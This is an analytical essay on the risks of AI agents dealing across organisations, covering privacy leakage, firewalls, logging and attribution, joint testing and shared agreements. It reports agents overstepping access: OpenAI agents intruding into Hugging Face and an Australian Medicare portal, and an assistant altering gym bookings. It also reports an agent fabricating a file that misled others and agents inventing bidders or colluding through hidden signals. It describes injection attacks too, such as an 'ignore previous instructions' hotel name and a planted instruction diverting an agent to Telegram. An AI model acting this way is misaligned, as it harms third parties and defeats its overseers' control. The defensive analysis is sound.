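GLM-5.3 did well on both privacy and helpfulness, so an agent can protect privacy well and still be helpful. The experiment had one agent serving several people, rather than agents from two organisations talking to each other. The nearest commercial equivalent is a supplier's agent that deals with competing buyers.

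### Working it out from harmless answers

A counterparty can also infer something the agent never said. Suppose the hotel's agent asks whether the guest needs a fridge, wants meals at fixed times and will need a container for used needles. The hotel has a practical reason for each question, but three yes answers together suggest that the guest has diabetes.

Yes-or-no answers narrow down the possibilities quickly, because *k* of them can distinguish up to 2^*k*. If a supplier's agent knows the buyer's maximum price is a whole number of dollars from $81 to $100, five truthful answers are enough to find it, since there are 20 possible prices and 2⁵ is 32.

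Refusals can also reveal information. An agent that says "no" when someone asks about asthma and epilepsy, but "I can't discuss that" when they ask about diabetes, has effectively answered. To avoid this, it would have to refuse every health question in the same way. *Harness-MU* (2026), which describes a system for agents with several users, includes a similar rule. Its agent may not say that only a particular colleague has access to a file, because that tells the person asking whom to approach.

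An earlier MAGPIE paper, also called *MAGPIE* (2025), treats both what an agent states outright and what others can infer from the whole conversation as disclosures. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect what others could infer from several messages together. A company could limit how many questions its agent will answer about one subject, but a hotel might also reach that limit while asking how to accommodate a guest with complicated needs.

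### A booking with placeholders

One way to stop an agent from revealing a fact is to keep the fact from it. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which the agent works with placeholders, and a separate layer of software holds the real values. The layer inserts a value into an outgoing message only if the recipient has permission to see it.

Suppose the contractor's travel profile lists a name, a mobile number, the need for a fridge and the medical reason for it. The software replaces the name, number and medical reason with placeholders before the assistant reads the profile. The hotel's agent then asks for the guest's details and the reason for the fridge.

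| Field | What the assistant sees and sends | What the separate layer does | What the hotel gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | NAME_1 | Inserts the name | Sam Lee |
| Mobile | PHONE_1 | Inserts the number | Sam's number |
| Nights | 2 | Leaves it alone | 2 |
| Room request | Fridge | Leaves it alone | Fridge |
| Reason for request | HEALTH_1 | Removes it, because the hotel has no permission | Nothing |

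The assistant tried to answer the question about the fridge, but it had no diagnosis to reveal. The hotel's agent can't change this, however persuasive it is, because the layer follows a fixed list of permissions.

The design has gaps. The hotel can still guess why a guest needs a fridge. If the contractor types "I'm diabetic" into the chat, the software has to recognise and replace the phrase before the assistant reads it, and the software will miss some wordings. Someone also has to set the right permissions for each type of recipient.

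Hiding values also makes the assistant worse at some tasks. It can't choose the nearest airport from ADDRESS_1 alone, or tell whether AGE_1 qualifies for a child's fare. The layer can do such checks itself or supply a less precise value, such as "Brisbane area". Reid and colleagues don't give a figure for how much leakage placeholders prevent.

### What firewalls between agents achieve

The evidence for using less precise values is better. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) built two filters, which they call firewalls, and tested them on the ConVerse attacks.

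The first, the data abstraction firewall, sits between the user's files and the assistant. It turns a home address into "the Paris area", an exact age into "adult" and a list of medicines into "has a food allergy" if the task only concerns meals. This firewall uses a language model, but it never receives the other agent's messages, so the other agent can't manipulate it into revealing more.

The second firewall converts incoming messages into fixed fields, such as a price or a room type, and an ordinary program checks each value. A hotel could call itself "ignore previous instructions", so the assistant receives only a label such as "hotel_1" instead of the name.

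With GPT-5 as the assistant, the travel-planning results were:

| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Share of the plan completed | Quality of the choices, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.6% | 8.07 |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 98.8% | 8.38 |
| Fixed fields for incoming messages only | 20.7% | 95.6% | 8.55 |
| Both | 7.8% | 95.6% | 8.42 |

Filtering incoming messages prevented more leaks than hiding the user's data. This is probably because the fixed fields have no place for a question about someone's retirement plans, so the assistant never receives it. A reasonable question that the designers didn't anticipate wouldn't reach the assistant either.

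The firewalls barely reduced GPT-5's performance, and its choices improved slightly, perhaps because it had less irrelevant material to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 86.7% of the plan with both firewalls and 90.5% without them, but that difference could be chance. The firewalls protected some models less well on subjects other than travel. Across all three subjects, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded 16.8% of the time, down from 72.9%.

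The test was fairly favourable to the firewalls. Two of ConVerse's three creators also worked on the firewalls, and the team derived the rules partly from a sample of the benchmark's attacks. Each subject needed its own rules and between 112 and 217 fields. A travel company that handles thousands of similar bookings could justify that work more easily than a company whose agent does something different every day.

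### Separate memories and outgoing filters

Neither firewall stops an agent from confusing two counterparties. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate working memory for each one, so that a supplier's agent dealing with two rival buyers can't tell one about the other's order. This works only if the separation is complete, because the agent can still mix up the two conversations if both feed into one shared set of notes.

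Separation also keeps useful information from the agent. A booking agent with separate memories for the airline and the hotel might not know that a delayed flight means a late check-in. A small program could pass on only the arrival time, but someone has to anticipate that need.

I haven't seen a direct measurement of how much separate memories reduce an agent's performance, but Yang and colleagues' meeting-scheduling test gives a rough idea of the effect of having less information. GLM-5.3 found a valid time in 85.2% of cases when participants disclosed their full availability at the start, and in 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. The agent could still ask for the rest, which an agent with separate memories might not be able to do.

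An outgoing filter is the last check before a message leaves. The one in Harness-MU searches each reply for protected text and replaces the whole reply with a stock refusal if it finds any. A counterparty can't persuade the filter to let protected text through, but the filter matches text without regard to meaning. A filter that blocks "diabetes" will let "needs insulin" through. If it blocks "100" to hide a price ceiling, it will also block a message ordering 100 units.

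A language model would catch more of these cases, but Abdelnabi and colleagues warn against using one at this point if it reads the conversation, because the other agent's messages could influence it too. A text search therefore suits account numbers and other fixed strings, but health information needs protection earlier.

### After the data has left

A company can't take back data that its agent has sent to another organisation. If the recipient is a hotel, for example, the hotel's agent may have saved the message in its memory, the hotel's systems may have logged it, and another agent may have received a copy. The hotel can promise to delete everything, but the sender can't check. Deletion also doesn't undo any use of the information, and a supplier that has seen a buyer's maximum price can still quote just below it after deleting the message.

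The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives duties to organisations that send personal data and those that receive it. A hotel that receives a guest's details for its own purposes becomes responsible for them and needs a lawful reason to keep them. A software supplier that only handles the data for the travel company must follow the company's instructions under a written contract. If the company's agent sends a diagnosis to the wrong hotel, the company may have to report the breach to a regulator, normally within 72 hours of discovering it. If the guest later has the right to have the data deleted, the company generally has to pass the request on to everyone it sent the data to, so it needs to know who they are.

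Guo and colleagues linked each leak in their test to a law. By their count, the agents broke the GDPR's general rules, such as the need for a lawful basis, more often than its special rule for sensitive data like health records. A language model made these judgements, and a court might disagree with some of them. But the pattern suggests that a company should also protect data that doesn't look sensitive.

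A customer may let a travel company use their phone number only for flight delays. If the company's agent sends just the number, the hotel's agent receives no information about that limit. The sender could attach the permitted purpose and a deletion date to each record, but this works only if the hotel's software reads and applies them. Reid and colleagues suggest that the companies map in advance which data will pass between them, so that each can check the flows against its own obligations. The map would cover planned transfers, but not information an agent adds to a message on its own.

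Data protection law usually doesn't cover a price ceiling or private code, so companies rely on contracts and trade secret law. A confidentiality agreement with a supplier doesn't by itself bind the supplier's subcontractors. Trade secret law generally protects information only while it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A coding agent that pastes private code into a public bug report could end that protection, even if the company deletes the post an hour later.

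How much of the damage a company can repair depends on what leaked. It can replace a stolen password or key, as Cline eventually did, and a buyer whose price ceiling has leaked can invite another supplier to bid. Because the contractor can't replace a leaked diagnosis, it makes sense to keep health details away from the agent altogether and have a person handle the few bookings that need them.

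## Tracing, monitoring and testing across two organisations

When an interaction between two organisations' agents goes wrong, someone has to work out which agent caused the problem and who is accountable for it. Reid and colleagues call this attribution. Inside one company, attribution depends mainly on good records, but when two companies deal with each other, each usually has records of only its own side.

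### Two logs of one order

Suppose a buyer needs 1,000 parts at $90 each and receives 10,000. It refuses to pay for the extra 9,000, which cost $810,000, and each company looks up the order in its own log.

| Time | Buyer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Purchasing agent orders 1,000 parts | Order for 1,000 parts arrives |
| 09:08 | No entry | Change to 10,000 parts arrives from the buyer's account |
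| 09:30 | Purchasing agent confirms 1,000 parts | No entry |
| 14:00 | No entry | 10,000 parts leave the factory |

The logs differ on everything after 09:00. Another of the buyer's agents might have sent the change at 09:08, or an outsider might have used the buyer's password. The supplier's agent might have misread a question about larger orders as a change. The 09:30 confirmation may never have arrived, or the supplier may have deleted it. Neither company can rule out any of this from its own records. Matching the entries also takes work if the companies use different order numbers or their clocks are a few minutes apart.

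It would help if every agent had an identifier that both companies recognise and can trace to a named owner. The supplier's entry for 09:08 might then show that the change came from the buyer's stock-planning agent, which uses the same account as the purchasing agent but writes to a different log. The buyer could find the message in that log. Reid and colleagues say identifiers should distinguish between running copies of an agent, since a company may run many. An agent shared by several departments also needs to record which department requested each task.

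The supplier could have written an identifier into its own log after the dispute began, so a digital signature is stronger evidence. The stock-planning agent signs its message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the quantity, the check fails. The supplier can therefore prove that the message came from someone with that agent's key and that nobody has altered it since. The buyer could still argue that someone had stolen the key.

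The buyer's signature on its 09:30 confirmation doesn't show that the supplier received the message. The supplier's software has to send back a signed receipt to prove that. If no receipt arrives, the buyer's agent can resend the message or alert a person before the parts leave at 14:00.

A signature shows that a party stood by a record, but the record may still be false. The supplier could sign a statement that 10,000 parts left the factory when the truck held only 4,000. But it couldn't later claim to have said something else, so the false statement would be easier to hold against it.

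Signed records leave room for other tricks. A company can withhold a record that hurts its case, or write one on Friday and date it Monday. A tamper-evident common log makes both harder. Both companies submit their records as they go, and software gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If H is the function that produces the code, the third fingerprint is:

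`h3 = H(record 3, h2)`

Changing record 2 changes `h2`, which changes `h3` and every fingerprint after it. If both companies keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, nobody can rewrite an earlier entry unnoticed. In the dispute, the log could show that the buyer submitted its 09:30 confirmation before the parts left, but not that the supplier's agent read it. Any record that nobody submitted would also be missing from the log.

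The companies can keep confidential terms out of the common log by submitting only a fingerprint of each record and revealing the record itself if there is a dispute. A bare price is easy to recover from its fingerprint, though, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of every price from $81 to $100 and compare them. Adding a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it prevents this. The companies also have to decide who runs the log, and whether their agents may keep trading when it is down.

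### Who issues the identities

Two companies with a standing agreement can exchange public keys directly, without an outside body. This is harder for a buyer with 200 suppliers that use agents from different vendors. Reid and colleagues, drawing on work by South and colleagues, say that mature standards can already link an agent to an accountable owner inside one organisation. Between organisations, identity systems are vulnerable to vendor lock-in, and no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making different vendors' systems work together.

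There is also no widely trusted public service that issues and checks agents' identities the way Let's Encrypt does for websites. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that would list agents along with signals about their accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that if those signals come from agents' reports on each other, groups of agents could inflate their own scores.

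Standards for communication between agents are more developed. Some AI firms have adopted A2A, although a firm's support for a standard doesn't show how many of its customers use it. A2A also leaves part of the identity problem unsolved, as Eon's engineers found. Even identifying the agent can be too coarse to trace a mistake. TM Forum says the Vodafone agent in its demonstration was a supervisor directing several specialists, so an identifier for "Vodafone's agent" would not show which of them had caused an error.

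Other standards deal with how a company manages its agents. Reid and colleagues list AIUC-1, which requires a record of everything a group of agents did on a task, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. A supplier could ask whether a buyer follows these standards, but it couldn't use them to look up an unfamiliar agent.

### When every record is available

Even if the buyer and supplier open all their logs and no record is missing, they can still disagree about the cause. Suppose the logs show that the stock-planning agent relied on a forecast with an extra zero, and that the supplier's agent accepted the tenfold increase without questioning it. They also show that the 09:30 confirmation arrived, but the supplier's agent didn't read it until the truck had left.

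Researchers trying to automate attribution also disagree about what to look for. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. Here that is the buyer's agent asking for 10,000 parts. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. The supplier could have corrected the quantity until 14:00, so under this definition the decisive step is the shipment. The two definitions therefore place the decisive step at different companies. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, which fits this order better but leaves open how to divide the bill.

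Automated methods also make many mistakes when judged by their own definitions. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes agent accuracy, how often a method identifies the right agent, from step accuracy, how often it finds the exact step. Finding the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found markedly lower step accuracy than agent accuracy for every method tested on the Who&When benchmark. In one result, direct screening by a language model identified the right agent 53% of the time and the right step 19%.

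Those tests used records of whole runs, and a company with only half the log would presumably do worse. A 53% success rate may be enough to help an investigator decide where to look first, but it is a poor basis for deciding who pays $810,000.

Reid and colleagues describe a real case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents running on different companies' models share a group chat and a file system, and people can see both. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, running on Claude Sonnet, to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name instead of pointing out that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Without the file, the error might not have spread. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't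 exist.

### Harm with no decisive step

Sometimes no single step is decisive. Suppose an order for 1,000 parts passes through four companies, and each company's agent adds 10% to the quantity it receives in case of shortages. The last company makes 1,464 parts (1,000 × 1.1⁴). Each log shows a sensible precaution, and removing any one of them would still leave 331 parts too many. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and hold all the participating agents collectively responsible for the outcome.

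Reid and colleagues treat the other two causes of failed attribution, missing records and a decisive step that is hard to identify, as problems that better record-keeping would solve. This is clearly right for missing records, but the AI Village case and the low step accuracy suggest that even complete records often don't show what caused a failure. Their suggestion to assign accountability to particular roles in advance may be more useful here. If the companies had agreed that whoever changes an order pays for errors in the change, they could settle the dispute over the 10,000 parts without tracing the error to a single cause.

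Someone has to compare orders along the whole chain to notice the surplus before anyone makes the parts, but each company sees only its own dealings. Companies can share only part of this information and still benefit. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, which Reid and colleagues cite, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The four companies could similarly share the original customer's demand, although a company that reveals how little it needs weakens its bargaining position. Such shared monitoring could also help detect collusion between suppliers' agents.

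A company can do some monitoring alone. Its software can hold any order that suddenly grows tenfold or alert a person when a confirmation gets no receipt. But people who review alerts all day start to miss things, so Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the real cases. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the company can expect them to miss a good share of similar errors in real orders.

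### How long attribution took in two incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show how slow attribution can be when nothing links the two organisations' records. In both, OpenAI's agents got into another organisation's systems without permission, rather than dealing with it under an agreement.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by a system of autonomous agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It could reconstruct what the agents had done on its systems, but didn't know which model they ran on. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

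The five days between the two announcements don't show how long OpenAI took to trace the attack. OpenAI said in its statement that its security team noticed the unusual activity internally, but gave no date.

It took longer to find out how many agents were involved. In late August, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that a review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, had found about 700 attacking agents instead of one or two. OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to do the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the two groups to events between 7 and 13 July, so the review couldn't establish what the agents did before or after that week.

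Hugging Face also had trouble using AI models to investigate its log. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Other companies may want to check before an incident that their chosen model won't block this kind of work.

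In the other incident, an OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's account, gives the most detailed timeline.

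| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent accesses the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
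| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

The email came 84 days after the access. For about eight weeks of that time, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, and better monitoring might have shortened that period. OpenAI did know during the remaining four weeks or so, and better logs would not have prevented that delay. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government was slow too, taking 12 days after it received the email to ask OpenAI for details. Its inquiry will also examine why its own systems missed the intrusion.

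A buyer and supplier under a standing agreement should be quicker, because each knows whom to call. But if the supplier doesn't notice that something is wrong, it depends on the buyer to discover and report the problem, as Services Australia depended on OpenAI.

### Testing agents that belong to different companies

Some failures occur only when two agents interact. Suppose a buyer's agent resends an order if it gets no receipt within 60 seconds. The supplier's agent usually replies in five seconds but takes 90 when it is busy, and it treats every message as a new order. Each agent can pass its own company's tests, but together they produce duplicate orders when the supplier's agent is busy. Neither company can test for this directly, because neither can install the other's agent on its own test system or inspect that agent's settings.

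The buyer can build simulated suppliers instead. These are easy to run thousands of times, and they can include behaviour that no real supplier would agree to demonstrate, such as lying about stock. But the buyer will find the duplicate orders only if it thinks to simulate a slow supplier. The buyer's assumptions about suppliers can also distort the results, as the MACH Alliance found when its simulated suppliers had no reason to walk away.

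In a joint trial, the two companies connect their actual agents in an isolated environment and give them invented orders. They can introduce faults, such as late replies, contradictory data or an agent that stops responding, and see whether the agents recover. The companies need to repeat each test because agents don't behave the same way every time. If duplicate orders occur in 1% of runs, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 runs have a 95% chance.

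Joint trials are more realistic, as Reid and colleagues point out, but they have drawbacks. A supplier can learn how the buyer's agent bargains, even if the trial uses invented spending limits. It can also enter a better-behaved agent than the one it uses for real orders. And the results go out of date when either company changes its model or instructions. A buyer with 50 suppliers that each update their agents four times a year would need 200 trials a year just to keep up.

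A sensible compromise is to hold a joint trial before the first real order and after any major change, and use simulated suppliers for all other tests. The companies can then use problems found in the joint trials to improve the simulations. Trials with many companies will need more preparation. Reid and colleagues say that researchers are still developing environments where independent organisations can enter their agents, and cite a programme by ARIA, a British research agency.

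### When both agents make the same mistake

Another weakness of a simulated supplier that runs on the buyer's own model is that it may misread the same things in the same way as the buyer's agent. Real suppliers can have this problem too, even if they use a different company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

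The figure of about 60% that Reid and colleagues quote for over 350 models comes from only one of the paper's datasets, which covered 71 models. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. On a larger dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer and a supplier that each choose the best model they can find may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

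Suppose both companies' agents misread the same 50 contract clauses, and each clause has three possible wrong readings. If each agent picked a wrong reading at random, they would agree on about 17 clauses, and their disagreement would expose the other 33. At the 60% rate, they would agree on 30, and their disagreement would expose only 20.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so some model had the correct answer in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. A company could send every disagreement to a person instead of taking a vote. This would catch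 most of the majority's mistakes, but with 15 models the person would probably also get many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

Both studies used exam-style questions, so they don't show how often two agents would agree on a wrong reading in real transactions. Agents can ask each other for clarification, which might expose a mistake. They can also talk each other into mistakes, as the agents in AI Village did with the contact list, even though they ran on models from several companies. A check that doesn't depend on a language model avoids this problem. In the disputed order, a few lines of ordinary code comparing the quantity with the buyer's usual orders would have caught the extra zero.

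## How far a shared agreement between organisations can contain the risks

A buyer can compare an order with its usual quantities on its own, but joint trials, common logs and agreed definitions all need the other company's cooperation. The argument for letting agents deal with each other under a shared agreement goes roughly like this:

1. Each organisation can govern its own agents.
2. An agreement can bind the organisations to do so, and to pay for the harm their agents cause.
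3. Common technical systems can enforce the agreement as fast as the agents act.
4. The remaining risk is therefore small enough to accept.

The conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption, that agents which each follow the rules will produce acceptable results together.

### Why the argument is plausible

Companies can already make contracts with each other despite having unreliable employees, because a contract needs only an employer who is responsible for them. Reid and colleagues want the same for agents, with an identifiable party responsible for each agent's actions and for the limits on it.

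Several industries already use shared rules for fast or dangerous dealings between organisations that don't control each other. Airlines follow common standards, and a national regulator can ground one that doesn't. Card networks set rules for who bears the loss when a customer disputes a payment, and they can fine or exclude a shop with too many disputes.

Electronic trading is the closest comparison to AI agents for speed. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash that briefly cut the value of US shares by about $1 trillion, according to Reid and colleagues. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in a heavily traded futures contract. No person could have stepped in that quickly. US exchanges later added automatic pauses for individual shares.

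These comparisons have limits. A card payment or a share order consists of a few fixed fields that software can check, but bargaining agents may exchange free text about partial deliveries and convenient dates, which is harder to check. Regulators, card networks and exchanges can also shut out an offender, but no such body oversees an ordinary contract between a buyer and a supplier. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that exchange fixed fields on a platform with an operator.

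### When an agent doesn't do what its principal signed

A company can sign an agreement to deal fairly, and its agent may still invent a rival bidder. Reid and colleagues call the difference between what a principal specifies and what its agent does the specification-execution gap. They warn that this gap also affects the principal's commitments under a shared agreement. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers' agents didn't even keep to the budgets in their instructions.

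The usual reply is that the agreement binds the company, not the agent. A company that has to pay for its agent's breaches has a reason to restrict the agent with ordinary software, which can enforce a price ceiling or a list of approved suppliers whether or not the agent understands these limits. This works for rules that a program can check, but no program can reliably check whether an agent negotiated in good faith.

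The restrictions also have to be right. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an invented example. A company gives its procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments, which appear in the logs as the trusted agent's normal work.

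A supplier in this example would receive an order that looked properly authorised. The agreement could settle who pays for it, but only the buyer could have prevented it, by giving the agent fewer permissions and checking them before each action.

### Breaches that nobody wants to report

An agreement does little if a company can profit by secretly breaking it. Suppose a supplier saves $50,000 by shipping inferior parts and has a 10% chance of getting caught. A penalty must exceed $500,000 to deter it, because only then is the expected penalty larger than the saving. If better inspection raises the chance to 50%, a penalty just above $100,000 is enough. Inspection is more practical for small suppliers, which may be unable to pay $500,000 even if the contract requires it.

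Collusion is harder to deter because the companies involved all gain from it at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues, citing Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), distinguish explicit and tacit collusion from steganographic collusion, in which agents hide signals, for example in their word choice or the timing of their bids. A monitor can read open messages and may notice prices that move together, but hidden signals are much harder to find.

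Reid and colleagues suggest making monitoring a condition of taking part. Each participant would share data about its agents, and common software would check for synchronised prices or bids. But rival suppliers who could see the pooled data would know each other's prices and find it easier to keep them high, so an independent body would have to hold the data.

Companies also keep ordinary failures quiet to protect their reputations. An agreement can require them to report incidents, though this probably works better with a reward for reporting. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty. A buyer and a supplier could similarly agree on a lower penalty for any mistake that the responsible company reports within a day. A lower penalty wouldn't help with tacit collusion, because the company may not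 know there is anything to report.

A large buyer can also write the agreement to suit itself, for example by demanding access to its suppliers' logs while refusing access to its own. A small supplier with few other customers will probably sign. If suppliers have to cover losses caused by the buyer's outdated permissions, the agreement shifts that risk to them without reducing it, because the buyer has less reason to keep the permissions up to date.

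Standard terms from a neutral body would help, and some countries limit what the stronger party can impose. Australia, for example, prohibits unfair terms in standard-form contracts with small businesses. To use such protections, though, a supplier has to be willing to challenge its biggest customer.

### Systems that see only their own channel

Shared systems can reject an invalid message or halt trading in milliseconds, but only for dealings that pass through them. An instruction planted by Zenity Labs moved an agent's conversation to Telegram, where a shared system would not have detected it. Reid and colleagues point out that a company whose agent has been diverted like this is operating in an open environment without knowing it.

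Each company can restrict its agent to approved services and have it treat links from the other side as text rather than follow them. The common system can't apply these restrictions inside each company, so fast enforcement still depends on each organisation governing its own agents well. The restrictions can also have gaps that appear only when an agent combines its tools. For example, an agent without email access might still send a message to an outsider by inviting them to a calendar event and writing the message in the description. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend having testers try to lure the agent out of its channel.

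Automatic halts have a different weakness. If agents can learn what triggers a halt, they can stop just short of triggering one. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the triggers secret, but this also prevents honest companies from planning for a halt.

### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Agents can cause harm together even if each one follows the rules. Suppose a buyer's agent orders 100 extra parts for each day that delivery times lengthen, so that the warehouse doesn't run out. The supplier's agent has limited capacity to sell, so it lengthens delivery times by one day for every 80 extra parts ordered.

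A broken machine then delays deliveries by one day. The buyer's agent orders 100 extra parts, the supplier's agent adds 1.25 days (one for every 80 extra parts), the buyer's agent orders another 125 parts, and so on. Each round is 1.25 times as large as the one before (100 ÷ 80), and the tenth alone adds 9.3 days. If the supplier's agent instead added a day for every 200 extra parts, each round would be half as large as the one before, and the total delay would settle at two days (1 + ½ + ¼ + …).

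Neither agent's rule is dangerous by itself. The buyer's rule works with one supplier and fails with the other, so approving agents one at a time can't reveal the problem. Bajaj and colleagues (2026), cited by Reid and colleagues, argue that safety depends on how agents are connected, not on the scale or alignment of their models. That claim seems too strong, since an agent that questioned its third increase in an hour would have broken the loop.

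The agreement can help by limiting extra orders to 200 parts a week, although this would also block orders needed to meet a real increase in demand. It could also make each change wait a day. Ten rounds would then take ten days instead of ten minutes, which would give someone time to notice but wouldn't make the changes any smaller.

The companies could also look for such loops before they start trading. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards that come from interactions between parts of a system. Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid, map who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, then look for commands that do harm in particular circumstances. Ordering 100 more parts is usually harmless, but it does harm when the last order caused the delay. To find this loop, the analysts need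 both companies' rules on one diagram, but a supplier may not want the buyer to see how it sets delivery times.

A stable system can also produce results that outsiders would reject. When suppliers' agents keep prices high, the suppliers may well consider the remaining risk acceptable, but their customers are not party to the agreement.

### What the rules cost

Companies can design their agents to follow conduct rules, and an arbitrator can apply the same rules in a dispute. Rules are easier to enforce if someone can test whether an agent followed them. For example, "state a stock figure only if the stock system confirms it" is much harder to argue over than "deal honestly". But a list of precise rules will have gaps, so an agreement probably needs some general rules too.

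A cooling-off period gives a company time to cancel a deal that its agent shouldn't have made, such as the $18,000 server purchase, but the supplier has to hold the stock in the meantime. The buyer's agent could also abuse the period by accepting offers from three suppliers, looking for a better price and cancelling at least two. A cancellation fee would discourage this, though it would also penalise a company that made an honest mistake.

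Quotas stop one agent from using up a shared resource. If 20 agents share 10,000 stock lookups a day, each could have 500. An agent with an urgent order would then have to stop at 500, even if other agents had lookups to spare. Charging for lookups would let the urgent order go ahead, but it would favour companies with more money.

Reputation systems record how agents have behaved, so each agent needs a lasting identity. Otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues also cite evidence that language models give praise too much weight when they combine reports about an agent, and say that reputation systems should reward negative reports. New suppliers start with no record, so they find it harder to compete. A supplier with a good record on small orders could still betray a buyer on a large one.

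Reid and colleagues suggest naming the arbitrator and the standard of evidence before a dispute arises. Even then, arbitration is slow and expensive. If a case costs $5,000, nobody will bring one over a $300 order, so an agent could overcharge by small amounts for years. The companies could instead collect small disputes and settle them together each month.

### Ten hours of approvals a day

Human approval is the safeguard companies are most likely to want for expensive deals. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 deals a day, software flags 5% of them, and a person needs six minutes to review each one. That makes 100 reviews, or ten hours of work a day. At $60 an hour, the reviews cost $600 a day, or 30 cents for each deal made, so wages aren't the main problem.

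At six minutes per deal, one person working eight hours could review 80 of the day's 100 deals. After five days, 100 deals would be waiting, some with expired offers. The reviewer could keep up by spending only 4.8 minutes on each deal, but would probably miss more. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

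Reviewers make mistakes even when they have enough time. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 deals are bad, the software flags 16 of them, and the reviewers catch 60% of those. They stop about ten bad deals, and the other ten go through. If the software flagged 10% of all deals, it might include 19 of the 20 bad ones, but reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day, and reviewers would see almost ten good deals for each bad one instead of about five. They might then approve more deals out of habit.

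Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority accepts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that continuous human oversight of all agents' work "becomes impractical at scale". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. This saves time, but agents built on similar models may all approve the same mistake. The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is needed.

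### Keeping agents narrow, or waiting for better ones

The agencies' position is more cautious than the argument for shared agreements. They say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This doesn't rule out interaction between agents from different organisations, but committing a company to a $900,000 order would hardly count as a low-risk task.

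Companies may lose little for now by restricting agents in this way. Reid and colleagues report that it isn't yet clear what viable uses exist for highly autonomous agents that deal with people outside the company.

Low-risk tasks can be hard to identify, though. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve their actions. The assistant was risky because it could change other people's bookings, even though booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. Companies should therefore look at an agent's powers as well as its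 task.

A company that limits its own agents to narrow tasks will still have to deal with other people's agents. An agent was able to change the gym's bookings without the gym deploying one itself.

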